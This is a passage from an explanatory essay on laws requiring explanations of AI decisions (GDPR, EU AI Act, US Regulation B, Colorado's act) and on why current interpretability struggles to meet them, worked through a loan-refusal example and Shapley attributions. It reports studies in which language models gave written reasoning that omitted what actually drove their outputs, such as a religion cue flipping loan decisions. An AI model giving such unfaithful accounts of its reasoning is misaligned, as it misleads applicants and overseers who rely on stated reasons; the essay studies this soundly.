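# When oversight laws demand explanations that current interpretability cannot deliver

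## Why a law can ask for more explanation than anyone can give

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell someone how an AI system works or why it produced a given output. Data protection law, credit law and newer statutes on AI contain such duties, which bind firms that build AI systems or use them to make decisions about people. The explanations would have to come from interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs and how well people can understand this. The field has working methods, but they are partial and sometimes unreliable, so a statute can require an explanation that no firm can produce. The philosopher Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the usual motives for wanting explanations call for something that is hard, perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system. Marino, a computer scientist writing shortly before the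 European Union's AI Act took effect, similarly complained that in places the Act requires things that researchers do not yet know how to provide.

Take a lender that refuses a loan. The applicant asks why.

In version A, a scoring model takes a few dozen inputs, such as income, existing debts, years in the job and missed payments, and estimates a 61 percent chance that the applicant will repay. The lender's cut-off is 70 percent, so the application fails. In version B, a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, reads the whole file (bank statements, an employer's letter and the applicant's own paragraph about what the money is for). It writes a page of reasoning and recommends refusal, and the lender follows the recommendation.

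Version A is close to ordinary practice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that the models that lead credit benchmarks are built from gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and that they outperform simpler, more readable models by enough that lenders will not give them up. The paper also says that both applicants and supervisors have an interest in the explanation. In most jurisdictions, applicants have a right to know why a decision was made, while supervisors want to know whether the stated reason is the one that determined it. A lender can give the applicant a reason and still fail to show the supervisor that it determined the decision.

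### What a trained model is

A model here is a very large formula. It takes in data about the applicant and produces a number or a piece of text, using stored values called parameters. People design the outline of the formula, but a training program sets the parameters. For version A, the program works through records of old loans that show whether each borrower repaid. It makes a prediction, measures the error with what researchers call a loss function, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats. A language model is trained in a similar loop, predicting the next word across a vast body of text, and ends up with billions of parameters. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that the settings engineers choose along the way can greatly change the results, so two teams with the same data may not get the same model.

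Nobody at the lender decided that two missed payments outweigh a recent pay rise. If the model behaves as though they do, it is because the training program found that pattern in old loans. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) contrasts today's neural networks with earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote knowledge down as symbols and rules. A person could follow the reasoning of those systems from start to finish.

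Publishing a model's parameters comes close to explaining its decisions only when the model is small enough. If version A were a plain weighted sum of thirty inputs, the weights would show how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. But version A has several hundred trees, so the effect of a missed payment depends on the other inputs, and no single weight gives it. Version B has no entry for missed payments among its parameters either. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that one could print every weight and every intermediate value in a neural network, and the printout would be a true account of how it reached its output. For all but trivial problems, they say, it would be neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Developers are in much the same position as the lender. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large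 language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's models learn in training as ones that "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose the lender sends the applicant a clear paragraph saying that her monthly debt payments were too high for her income. This explanation may convince everyone who reads it and still not be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the terms researchers still use for this difference. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. To be faithful, the lender's paragraph must name what caused the refusal.

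A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside one of the company's Claude models when it adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel, one approximating the total and the other determining the last digit, and combines them to get 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which is a valid way to add the numbers but not the one the model used.

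Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran something very like version B. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, made paired versions of each that differed in one attribute, and compared the decisions. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused one application and approved the other. Its written reasoning (the step-by-step text it produced before its answer) did not cite religion in either case. In that reasoning, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other.

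Across the whole set, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. This is a small average effect on synthetic files, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it a systematic shift rather than a finding of discrimination. For an explanation duty, though, the individual refusal matters more than the average. The debt ratio in that refusal comes from the file, and a lender would normally consider it, so an applicant who received the reasoning as her explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

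Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights would describe the model. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it carries legal consequences, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the same problem in credit, where a fluent rationale with no grounding in the model can persuade people better than the correct one.

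Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist, so they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, offers one way to measure the shortfall, by comparing the factors that the explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. The actual influences are hard to identify, and researchers infer them from indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A regulator who wanted to enforce a duty to give the true reason would therefore have no agreed test for whether a lender had done so.

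### What the applicant may want to know

"Why was I refused?" can be a request for at least four things.

She may want to know the procedure: which data the lender collected, which model it used, where it set the cut-off, and whether an employee looked at the result. The lender can answer all of these questions in both versions if it keeps good records, and it doesn't need interpretability to do so.

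She may want to know what in her application caused a refusal rather than an approval. This is the request that calls for a faithful explanation. In version A, some methods give approximate answers. In version B, the obvious source is the model's written reasoning, but the religion experiment shows what that reasoning can leave out.

The applicant may instead want a justification. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation picks out the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also details why the decision is right and just. Suppose the lender's published policy rules out loans to anyone whose debt payments exceed 45 percent of income, and hers are 52 percent. The refusal is justified under the policy, regardless of how the model reached it. Conversely, an analysis of the scoring model might show convincingly that her postcode caused the refusal, yet the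 lender may have no acceptable reason to offer. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, thinks justification is what people are really owed, and that AI developers should aim for systems whose decisions can be defended under society's rules and norms. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word more broadly, for whether the lender should be using this model on anyone. Experts settle that from the model's track record, and a single applicant can't be expected to check it.

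A lender can justify a decision more easily than it can identify what caused it, so under pressure it will be inclined to offer a justification instead. Public law has long experience with this substitution. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reviews the American rule that courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Whether it gave adequate reasons is also a separate question from whether it was right. The rule binds public bodies and not private lenders, but it shows that lawyers tend to assume the reason given is the reason relied on. That is a fair working assumption when a human official cites the 45 percent policy. If a language model cites it, somebody would have to check that the model relied on it, and interpretability cannot yet reliably provide that check.

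Finally, she may want grounds for contesting the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information she can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require the information to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. It need not be enough to win the review or concern the model's inner workings.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe three such grounds, and each of them fits the loan:

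- Wrong data. The file contains a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. The lender removes it, runs the model again, and the application passes. Nobody has explained anything.
- Disagreeing models. The lender could have trained a hundred models on the same records, all about equally accurate, differing only in minor or arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. Say 60 of them refuse this applicant and 40 approve her. If approval is the correct answer, 60 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. So a model drawn at random from the hundred has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her, provided her data are accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.
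- Overlooked evidence. She has signed a contract for a better-paid job, and the model has no input for it.

Knowing something about how a model works may give a rejected loan applicant no grounds to contest its decision. Suppose an analysis finds that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That is absurd, and it is good evidence that the model gets some applications like hers wrong, but it does not establish that the model got hers wrong.

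An important exception is a complaint that the lender acted on a forbidden attribute, because the cause of the decision is then the ground for contesting it. Huang and Grote argue that a person who would have succeeded had she been of another race, with everything else held fixed, has enough to demand a review, even if race was not the main factor. They also note that this information is little help in planning the next application, because forbidden attributes are usually ones a person cannot change. An applicant told to pay off a credit card has advice for next year but no evidence of discrimination. To contest the decision, an applicant in the religion experiment would need to know that religion affected it, which the written reasoning left out.

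Whether an explanation duty is impossible to meet depends on what it requires. Gyevnar and colleagues think many computer scientists get this wrong when they call legal transparency rules infeasible. Computer scientists treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system, its makers and the people it affects, and want it for other purposes, such as assigning blame when something goes wrong. A lender can readily disclose its procedure or let an applicant correct her file, but it may be technically impossible, with any available method, to state the true cause of a language model's recommendation. If a statute requires only that the lender "explain" a decision, the lender can choose which of these duties to meet. Gyevnar and colleagues cite the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warn of the "illusion of a legal right", in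 which firms may keep making poor automated decisions as long as each applicant receives an explanation, usable or not.

### Three kinds of rule

Legislators who want the lender to treat applicants properly do not have to ask for explanations. They have roughly three options.

A mandated mechanism is a rule that requires a particular method, such as producing an explanation or assigning a human reviewer. It might require the lender to state the main reasons for its decision in every refusal letter.

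A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. For example, it might require that no more than one lending decision in a thousand change when only the religion or sex stated in the file is different.

A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, document and run its own process for controlling a risk. Under such a rule, a lender would have to work out how its model could mistreat applicants, choose its own tests and safeguards, and keep records that an auditor can inspect.

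Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort types of regulation by when the regulator steps in: while the firm is acting (which they call technology-based regulation), once there is an output to measure, or earlier, while the firm is planning. Where a disclosure rule is meant to inform people, they count disclosure as the goal of the regulation rather than a means. Suppose a lender must send a loan applicant a letter explaining its decision. If the purpose is for her to understand what happened, the lender has failed if she cannot understand the letter. If the purpose is fair lending, the letter is only a means to that end, and other means might work better.

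The lender's position raises three questions. What do courts and legislators do with a duty that nobody can perform? How does such a duty affect the models that firms build and the explanations they give? Should the rules prescribe mechanisms at all, or should they set results and let firms decide how to achieve them?

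## What current laws require to be explained

The lender's duties depend on where it lends. In the European Union, it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, a 2024 statute that sorts AI systems by risk. In the United States, federal law has since the 1970s required creditors to give reasons for refusing credit, and a Colorado statute on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. These duties sound similar, but some differences in their wording determine whether the lender in version B faces an impossible task or only a tedious one.

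### A phone contract in Vienna

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the firm that controls their data when a computer makes an important decision about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

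The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose the logic behind the score. The firm objected that this was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. The firm had told CK little beyond her score and the claim that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". There were also clear signs that the information it gave her was false, since it showed very good credit standing while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

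The firm disclosed nothing further. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna had to decide what the firm should hand over. The court's expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

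The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data in reaching the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since few customers could follow either one. The firm cannot avoid explaining by arguing that its calculations are too complex. The Court suggested that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

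The word "actually" requires the lender to give a faithful explanation. A clear and sensible account of some other procedure would not satisfy the duty. The Court applied the word this way to Dun & Bradstreet. If the assessment the firm sent CK differed from the one that prevented her contract, the firm must explain how it reached the latter.

The Court did not require a complete explanation, though. It rephrased the Austrian court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, then repeated most of that wording in its answer but left out "exhaustive". The Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the ruling's references to principles also suggest that the explanation should cover how the data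 were used. Any lender with decent records can say which data it used, but it is hard to explain how a language model used them.

The judgment covers the procedure and at least part of the cause, two of the four things an applicant may want to know. It doesn't require the firm to justify the refusal. The Court's stated purpose is to let the applicant contest the decision.

The Court held that if a firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever a trade secret was at stake. So the authority or court may be able to examine the model even when the applicant cannot. This helps a good deal in version A, where a court's expert could run the applicant's file through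 the scoring model. In version B, the lender may be renting the language model from another company and have no parameters to hand over, and even an expert who obtained them could not work out the reason for the decision from them.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lending decision may still count as one if a loan officer clicks "accept" on every recommendation. In an earlier case, decided in 2023 and involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

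The judgment looks demanding but manageable for version A. The lender can list the inputs, state the 70 percent cut-off, lower the applicant's debts in the file until the estimate crosses the cut-off, and report that level of debt. The lender can also edit the file and rerun the model in version B, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they changed one sentence about religion, but it has to think of the right edit first. If it tries different incomes and debts but never removes the religious sentence, it will report true counterfactuals and miss the one the applicant most needed. The lender can also quote the instructions it gave the model as the "principles" applied, but it can't yet show that the model followed them.

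### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) describes layered duties for such systems. The provider must write technical documentation that covers the system's design, logic and performance, and must give the deployer instructions for use. The applicant receives an explanation only from the deployer, and only under Article 86.

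Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. These articles mostly ask for procedural information, plus enough information about causes for a loan officer to know when to distrust a score. Qualifiers such as "appropriate" leave open how accurate that information must be.

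For version A, a provider could meet Article 13 with a good manual, test results for different groups of borrowers, and a tool that shows which inputs lowered a score. Version B's provider can write the same kind of manual, but individual decisions are harder to interpret. A loan officer who reads the model's page of reasoning will feel that she can interpret the output, but Article 14 is supposed to make sure that she interprets it correctly. In the religion experiment, an officer who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the debt ratio explained the refusal.

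Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require full automation, so it also covers decisions a loan officer makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In lending, applicants will therefore probably use it mainly when a person took some real part in the decision.

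The "main elements of the decision" depend on how the loan officer uses the model's recommendation. Suppose the officer in version B reads the recommendation, sees that debts take 52 percent of the applicant's income, and refuses the loan because the policy limit is 45 percent. The main elements are then the ratio and the policy, and she can state them truthfully without knowing how the model works internally. If she refuses only because the model recommended it, the main elements are whatever factors produced the recommendation. The applicant could receive the same letter in both cases. The article does not explicitly require accuracy, although an explanation that names the wrong elements could hardly count as meaningful.

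It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If that date still holds, applicants can already rely on it. However, the right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the part of the Act that the amendment was meant to delay. If those rules do not yet apply, the right does not yet cover any systems. This second reading seems more natural, since it would be odd to give people a right against deployers when suppliers do not yet have to give those deployers any information. A cautious lender would still prepare to answer requests for an explanation. The uncertainty matters little for fully automated refusals, because the GDPR already applies to them.

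### Principal reasons in American credit law

The American duty to explain is older and narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a creditor to tell a rejected applicant why it refused her credit, or that she may ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the ...". The creditor cannot just cite internal policy or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

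The official commentary on Regulation B contains the requirements that matter for complex models. The creditor's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and they may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This is again a duty of faithfulness. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" even if the applicant can't tell whether she has moved too often or stayed too long in one place.

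A notice like this gives the applicant only the cause of the decision, not a justification. It helps her contest the decision only if she notices that the named factor is wrong in her file. Even to write a notice this short, the lender has to know that the factor it calls a principal reason mattered more than the others.

The commentary lets creditors choose their own method for this. One method it describes compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors where she falls furthest short become her reasons. That works well for a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns points that add up to the score. In version A, the several hundred trees do not award points factor by factor, so the lender first has to produce something like points using feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among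 its inputs. Version B has no fixed list of factors. The lender can ask the model for its principal reasons and will get a fluent answer, but would struggle to show that those were the factors "actually considered". The federal consumer finance bureau took the view in 2022 that a model's opacity does not excuse a lender from giving the reasons.

### Colorado's thirty days

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the AI company X.AI sued in April 2026 to block the act, the federal government moved to join the suit, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement in the meantime. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The lawsuit challenged the 2024 act, so it does not in itself put the new one on hold.

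Colorado's old act would have required firms to assess their systems every year, run a risk management programme and take care to prevent discrimination. The new act drops these duties and relies mainly on disclosure, a right to correct data and a right to human review. It keeps the duty to explain, which may be harder for firms using complex models to perform honestly than the duties it dropped.

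The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has fairly mild requirements. When an automated system materially influences an important decision that goes against a consumer, the firm using it has thirty days to send her a plain description of the decision and of "the role" the system played. The firm must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The word "reasons" does not appear in this list. A lender could arguably describe the system's role by writing that it recommended refusal and an employee followed the recommendation.

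The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 go "well beyond the statute", as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips observed in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the disclosure must give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rests on an inference about the consumer, the firm must identify the inference and the data behind it. If it rests on a score, the firm must disclose the score. A firm fails to comply if it is "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" for the system's influence. This is the strictest wording in any of the duties here, because the inability to explain is itself a violation. A firm that could not explain its model would have to stop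 using it for such decisions or break the law.

The draft's own examples of a good explanation give little detail. In one, it is specific enough to say that the outcome was based on the applicant's credit score and length of employment. In another, a bank's system decides to send a customer's unpaid card debt to collections. The sample letter gives the principal reason as "inferences about your likelihood of repaying your debt", based on location, credit score and payment history. This is accurate, but almost every credit model infers the likelihood of repayment from data of that kind. The letter does not tell the customer which item counted against her or how.

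Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on a later draft, describes the problem well in *Making review rights usable*, on the research site Contestability. A rejected job applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears instead that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also asks the department to separate the factors that generated a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, a distinction that Article 86 blurs.

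The strict clause may hardly matter for a refused loan, because the Colorado Department of Law draft lets a creditor rely on the notice it already sends under federal law. The creditor must send that notice within thirty days of the decision and add the details about the system and the applicant's rights. Our lender's reasons would therefore have to meet Regulation B's standard, and Colorado's "not able to explain" rule would apply mostly to decisions without a federal notice, such as the one about collections.

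The statute's definition of human review contains another causal duty. After a refusal, the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider, to the extent this is commercially reasonable. That person must look at the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". An attribution chart might provide that information in version A, but in version B the reviewer would have little beyond the model's written reasoning. She can still reach a sound decision by reading the file herself, but she can't easily meet the requirement about principal factors.

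A lender may not get much help from the company that made its model. Colorado law requires developers to give their customers the information they need to make the required disclosures, but only if the system was marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise intended for consequential decisions. A lender that builds its system on a general-purpose language model could therefore owe applicants an explanation even though the model's developer has no duty to provide the information needed for it.

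A second draft of the rules followed on 6 October, and final rules are due by the time the act takes effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in late November that the act was still due to take effect on 1 January. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and go further in one respect, since they require a business to say, on request, how the system processed the person's information to generate the output, including the parameters. California's rules apply only where the system makes the decision without real human involvement.

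Firms' objections to the October draft suggest what they find hard. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objects to a requirement to name every source of personal data, including the sources behind a data broker's files, and calls it "operationally infeasible". This is a record-keeping problem that would exist even if the model were a simple checklist. Crenshaw also objects to disclosing scores, because people could use them to work out how a model operates.

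Another complaint, from Crenshaw, is that the October draft confuses correlation with causation in human decisions. The draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it, but a careful reviewer may reach the same answer on independent grounds. The complaint is fair, though it is hard to see what other evidence a regulator could use. Nobody can observe from outside whether the recommendation swayed the loan officer, and she may not know herself. The draft lets the firm rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information or that the firm consistently applies a fixed cut-off. Firms get no similar help when they must give reasons for a model's output but cannot tell what inside the model caused it.

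At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, as Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that until 2030 firms usually get sixty days to fix a violation. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust.

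### The duties side by side

The table shows what each duty means for the two versions of the lender. The Colorado row follows the August draft for decisions without a federal credit notice.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What it asks for | Accuracy | Version A (scoring model) | Version B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) | Firm controlling the data, to the person | Procedure and cause, so that she can contest | The procedure and principles "actually applied", but not exhaustively | Feasible: inputs, cut-off and what would have changed the result | Partly feasible: the lender can test changes to the file but cannot state the model's principles |
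| AI Act Arts. 13–14 | Provider to deployer; both must enable oversight | Procedure, and enough about causes to interpret outputs | Enough for correct interpretation, with qualifying words | Feasible | Manual feasible; correct interpretation of a single output doubtful |
| AI Act Art. 86 | Deployer to affected person | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No explicit standard beyond "clear and meaningful" | Feasible | Feasible if a person really decided on stated grounds; otherwise doubtful |
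| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | Cause, as a short list of principal reasons | Factors actually considered or scored | Feasible with attribution, if the attribution is right | No reliable way to rank what mattered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 with draft rules | Firm using the system, to consumer | Role of the system and principal reasons; human review on request | Accurate; inability to explain is a violation | As for Regulation B | On a strict reading, the firm may not use the model |

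### A causal account or usable reasons

People who think these laws require the impossible read them as requiring a causal account of the model. Marino makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. The opposite view, close to that of Gyevnar and colleagues, is that the laws require only reasons a person can use.

The second view has a lot in its favor. The Court of Justice rejected the formula and the step-by-step description, although these were the closest Dun & Bradstreet could have come to a full causal account. Regulation B does not require creditors to explain how or why a factor counted, and Colorado's sample letters are very short. Sovrano and colleagues likewise define an explanation as an answer to a question that helps somebody understand, and they note that explanations in law need not be purely causal.

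A usable reason must also be the actual reason for the decision. The GDPR judgment says "actually applied", the commentary on Regulation B says "actually considered or scored", and Colorado's draft says "accurately". None of these texts allows the lender to refuse the applicant with a model nobody understands, then pick something in her file that would have worried a sensible banker and send her that as the reason, even if she could act on it.

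The laws require very little explanation, but they require it to be true. A lender only has to make one or two statements about how its model works, such as "your debts were a principal reason", and doesn't have to describe the model's workings in full. Even a statement this short can still be hard to establish, because the lender has to identify what caused the output and rank those causes.

In the religion experiment, the debt ratio that the model cited may have been a real reason for the refusal, because the model might well have approved the same application with half the debt. But the religious sentence also changed the outcome, so a notice that left it out might omit a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids. The lender could not detect this breach from the model's reasoning.

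The European duty sounds more ambitious than the American one but may be easier to meet for version B. If a court accepts statements of the form "with debts of 40 percent of income, the result would have been different", the lender can check them by running the model several times on the altered file, without ranking any factors. The American duty requires a shorter explanation, but the lender has to rank the factors to give it. The European advantage depends on national courts adopting the Court's suggestion, which it made about a conventional credit profile. National courts might well expect more from a firm whose model reads personal letters.

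### Matching methods to the AI Act

If faithfulness is the main obstacle, it would help to know which explanation methods are faithful enough for which legal duty. Sovrano and colleagues tried to answer this systematically for the AI Act. They studied post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, and narrowed more than a hundred methods from 30 published surveys to ten. A legal expert on the team translated each relevant article of the Act into properties an explanation would need.

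For Article 86, they concluded, an explanation must not name factors that played no part or omit factors that did. It must be short and change little when the case changes only slightly, but it does not have to cover the model's full rationale. For Articles 13 and 14, they dropped the brevity requirement and added reasonable completeness and resistance to manipulation. This fits the reading above rather well, since they treated faithfulness as mandatory for the letter to the applicant even though they started from a broad, non-causal definition of explanation.

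They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT proposed initial ratings from the literature, and the researchers checked and changed every one. A formula turned each method's ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each article, giving mandatory properties more weight than optional ones. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, scored highest for every provision they studied, with 0.80 for Article 86. Anchors came second for Article 86, with 0.68. It finds a short if-then rule that is enough to determine the model's output, such as "if debts exceed half of income, refuse".

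Anchors ranks second despite receiving the lowest possible rating for stability. It searches partly at random, so it can return different rules on different runs. The study treats stability as mandatory for Article 86, but its formula averages over three groups of properties. Anchors gets 0.70 for faithfulness, about 0.33 for robustness and a perfect 1.00 for brevity, which average out at 0.68, so its brevity makes up for its instability. A court would be unlikely to accept this, since the lender could give the same applicant different reasons on different days. DiCE, which searches for small changes to an application that would reverse the decision, also gets the lowest rating for stability, and it produces the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case.

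The methods kept the same order when the researchers shifted the legal weights up and down by as much as 0.2. The researchers did not vary the ratings, which involved most of the judgment. The study also fits version A much better than version B. Version A has a few dozen inputs to divide a score among, but version B includes a bank statement and an employer's letter, so somebody first has to decide what counts as one input.

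Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance and that the ratings only compare these ten methods with one another. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness therefore mean that it did better than the other nine. Those marks apply to SHAP values that a lender calculates exactly. Approximate values can be less faithful, according to the study.

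## Explaining scores with attributions and counterfactuals

The lender in version A has a scoring model with a few dozen inputs, and software that can turn any score into a list of reasons within seconds. The best-known method for this is SHAP, which Sovrano and colleagues ranked highest for the AI Act. Even exact SHAP values depend on whom the applicant is compared with, and the law mostly leaves that choice to the lender.

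### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution takes the gap between the refused applicant's score and the better score of another applicant, called the reference, and divides it among the inputs. If the model is a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times the difference in its value between the two applicants. In version A, the effect of a missed payment depends on the other inputs, so its share depends on the order in which the lender counts the inputs.

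Shapley values, which come from a 1953 proposal in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, get around this by averaging over every order. For a loan, the steps are:

1. Start with the reference applicant's file and note its score.
2. Switch the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values. After each switch, run the model again and credit the change in score to the input that has just switched.
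3. Do this for every possible order of switching.
4. Average the credits that each input received.

As a formula, the share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_j$ is the part of the gap that the method assigns to input $j$.
- $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $n$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is a group of inputs that does not include $j$, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
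- $v(S)$ is the model's score for a mixed file, which has the refused applicant's values for the inputs in $S$ and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The square bracket is therefore the change in score when $j$ switches too.
- The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ switch before $j$. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

The shares that SHAP assigns to an applicant's features always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. The reference score is usually an average over many applicants drawn from the training data. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a 2022 paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a method closer to what a refusal letter needs. It compares the refused applicant with one approved reference and divides the difference in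 their estimated chances of default among the features.

A two-input model is small enough to work through by hand. Its risk score is the applicant's debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, multiplied by her number of late payments. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 3. An applicant who owes $20,000 and has paid late three times scores 2 × 3 = 6. The table divides that 6 between debt and late payments twice, once against each of two reference applicants who scored 0 and got their loans.

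| Reference (debt, late payments) | Order of switching | Credit to debt | Credit to late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Debt first | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | Late payments first | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | **Average** | **1.5** | **4.5** |
| (0, 1) | Debt first | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | Late payments first | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | **Average** | **4** | **2** |

In the top row, the reference has no late payments, so doubling her debt leaves the score at zero and debt gets no credit. Adding the late payments then raises the score from 0 to 6, so they get all the credit.

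### Whom to compare her with

The principal reason for our applicant's score depends on whom she is compared with. It is her late payments if the comparison is with someone who owes 10,000 dollars and always pays on time, but her debt if the comparison is with someone who owes nothing and has paid late once. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same model and the same applicant.

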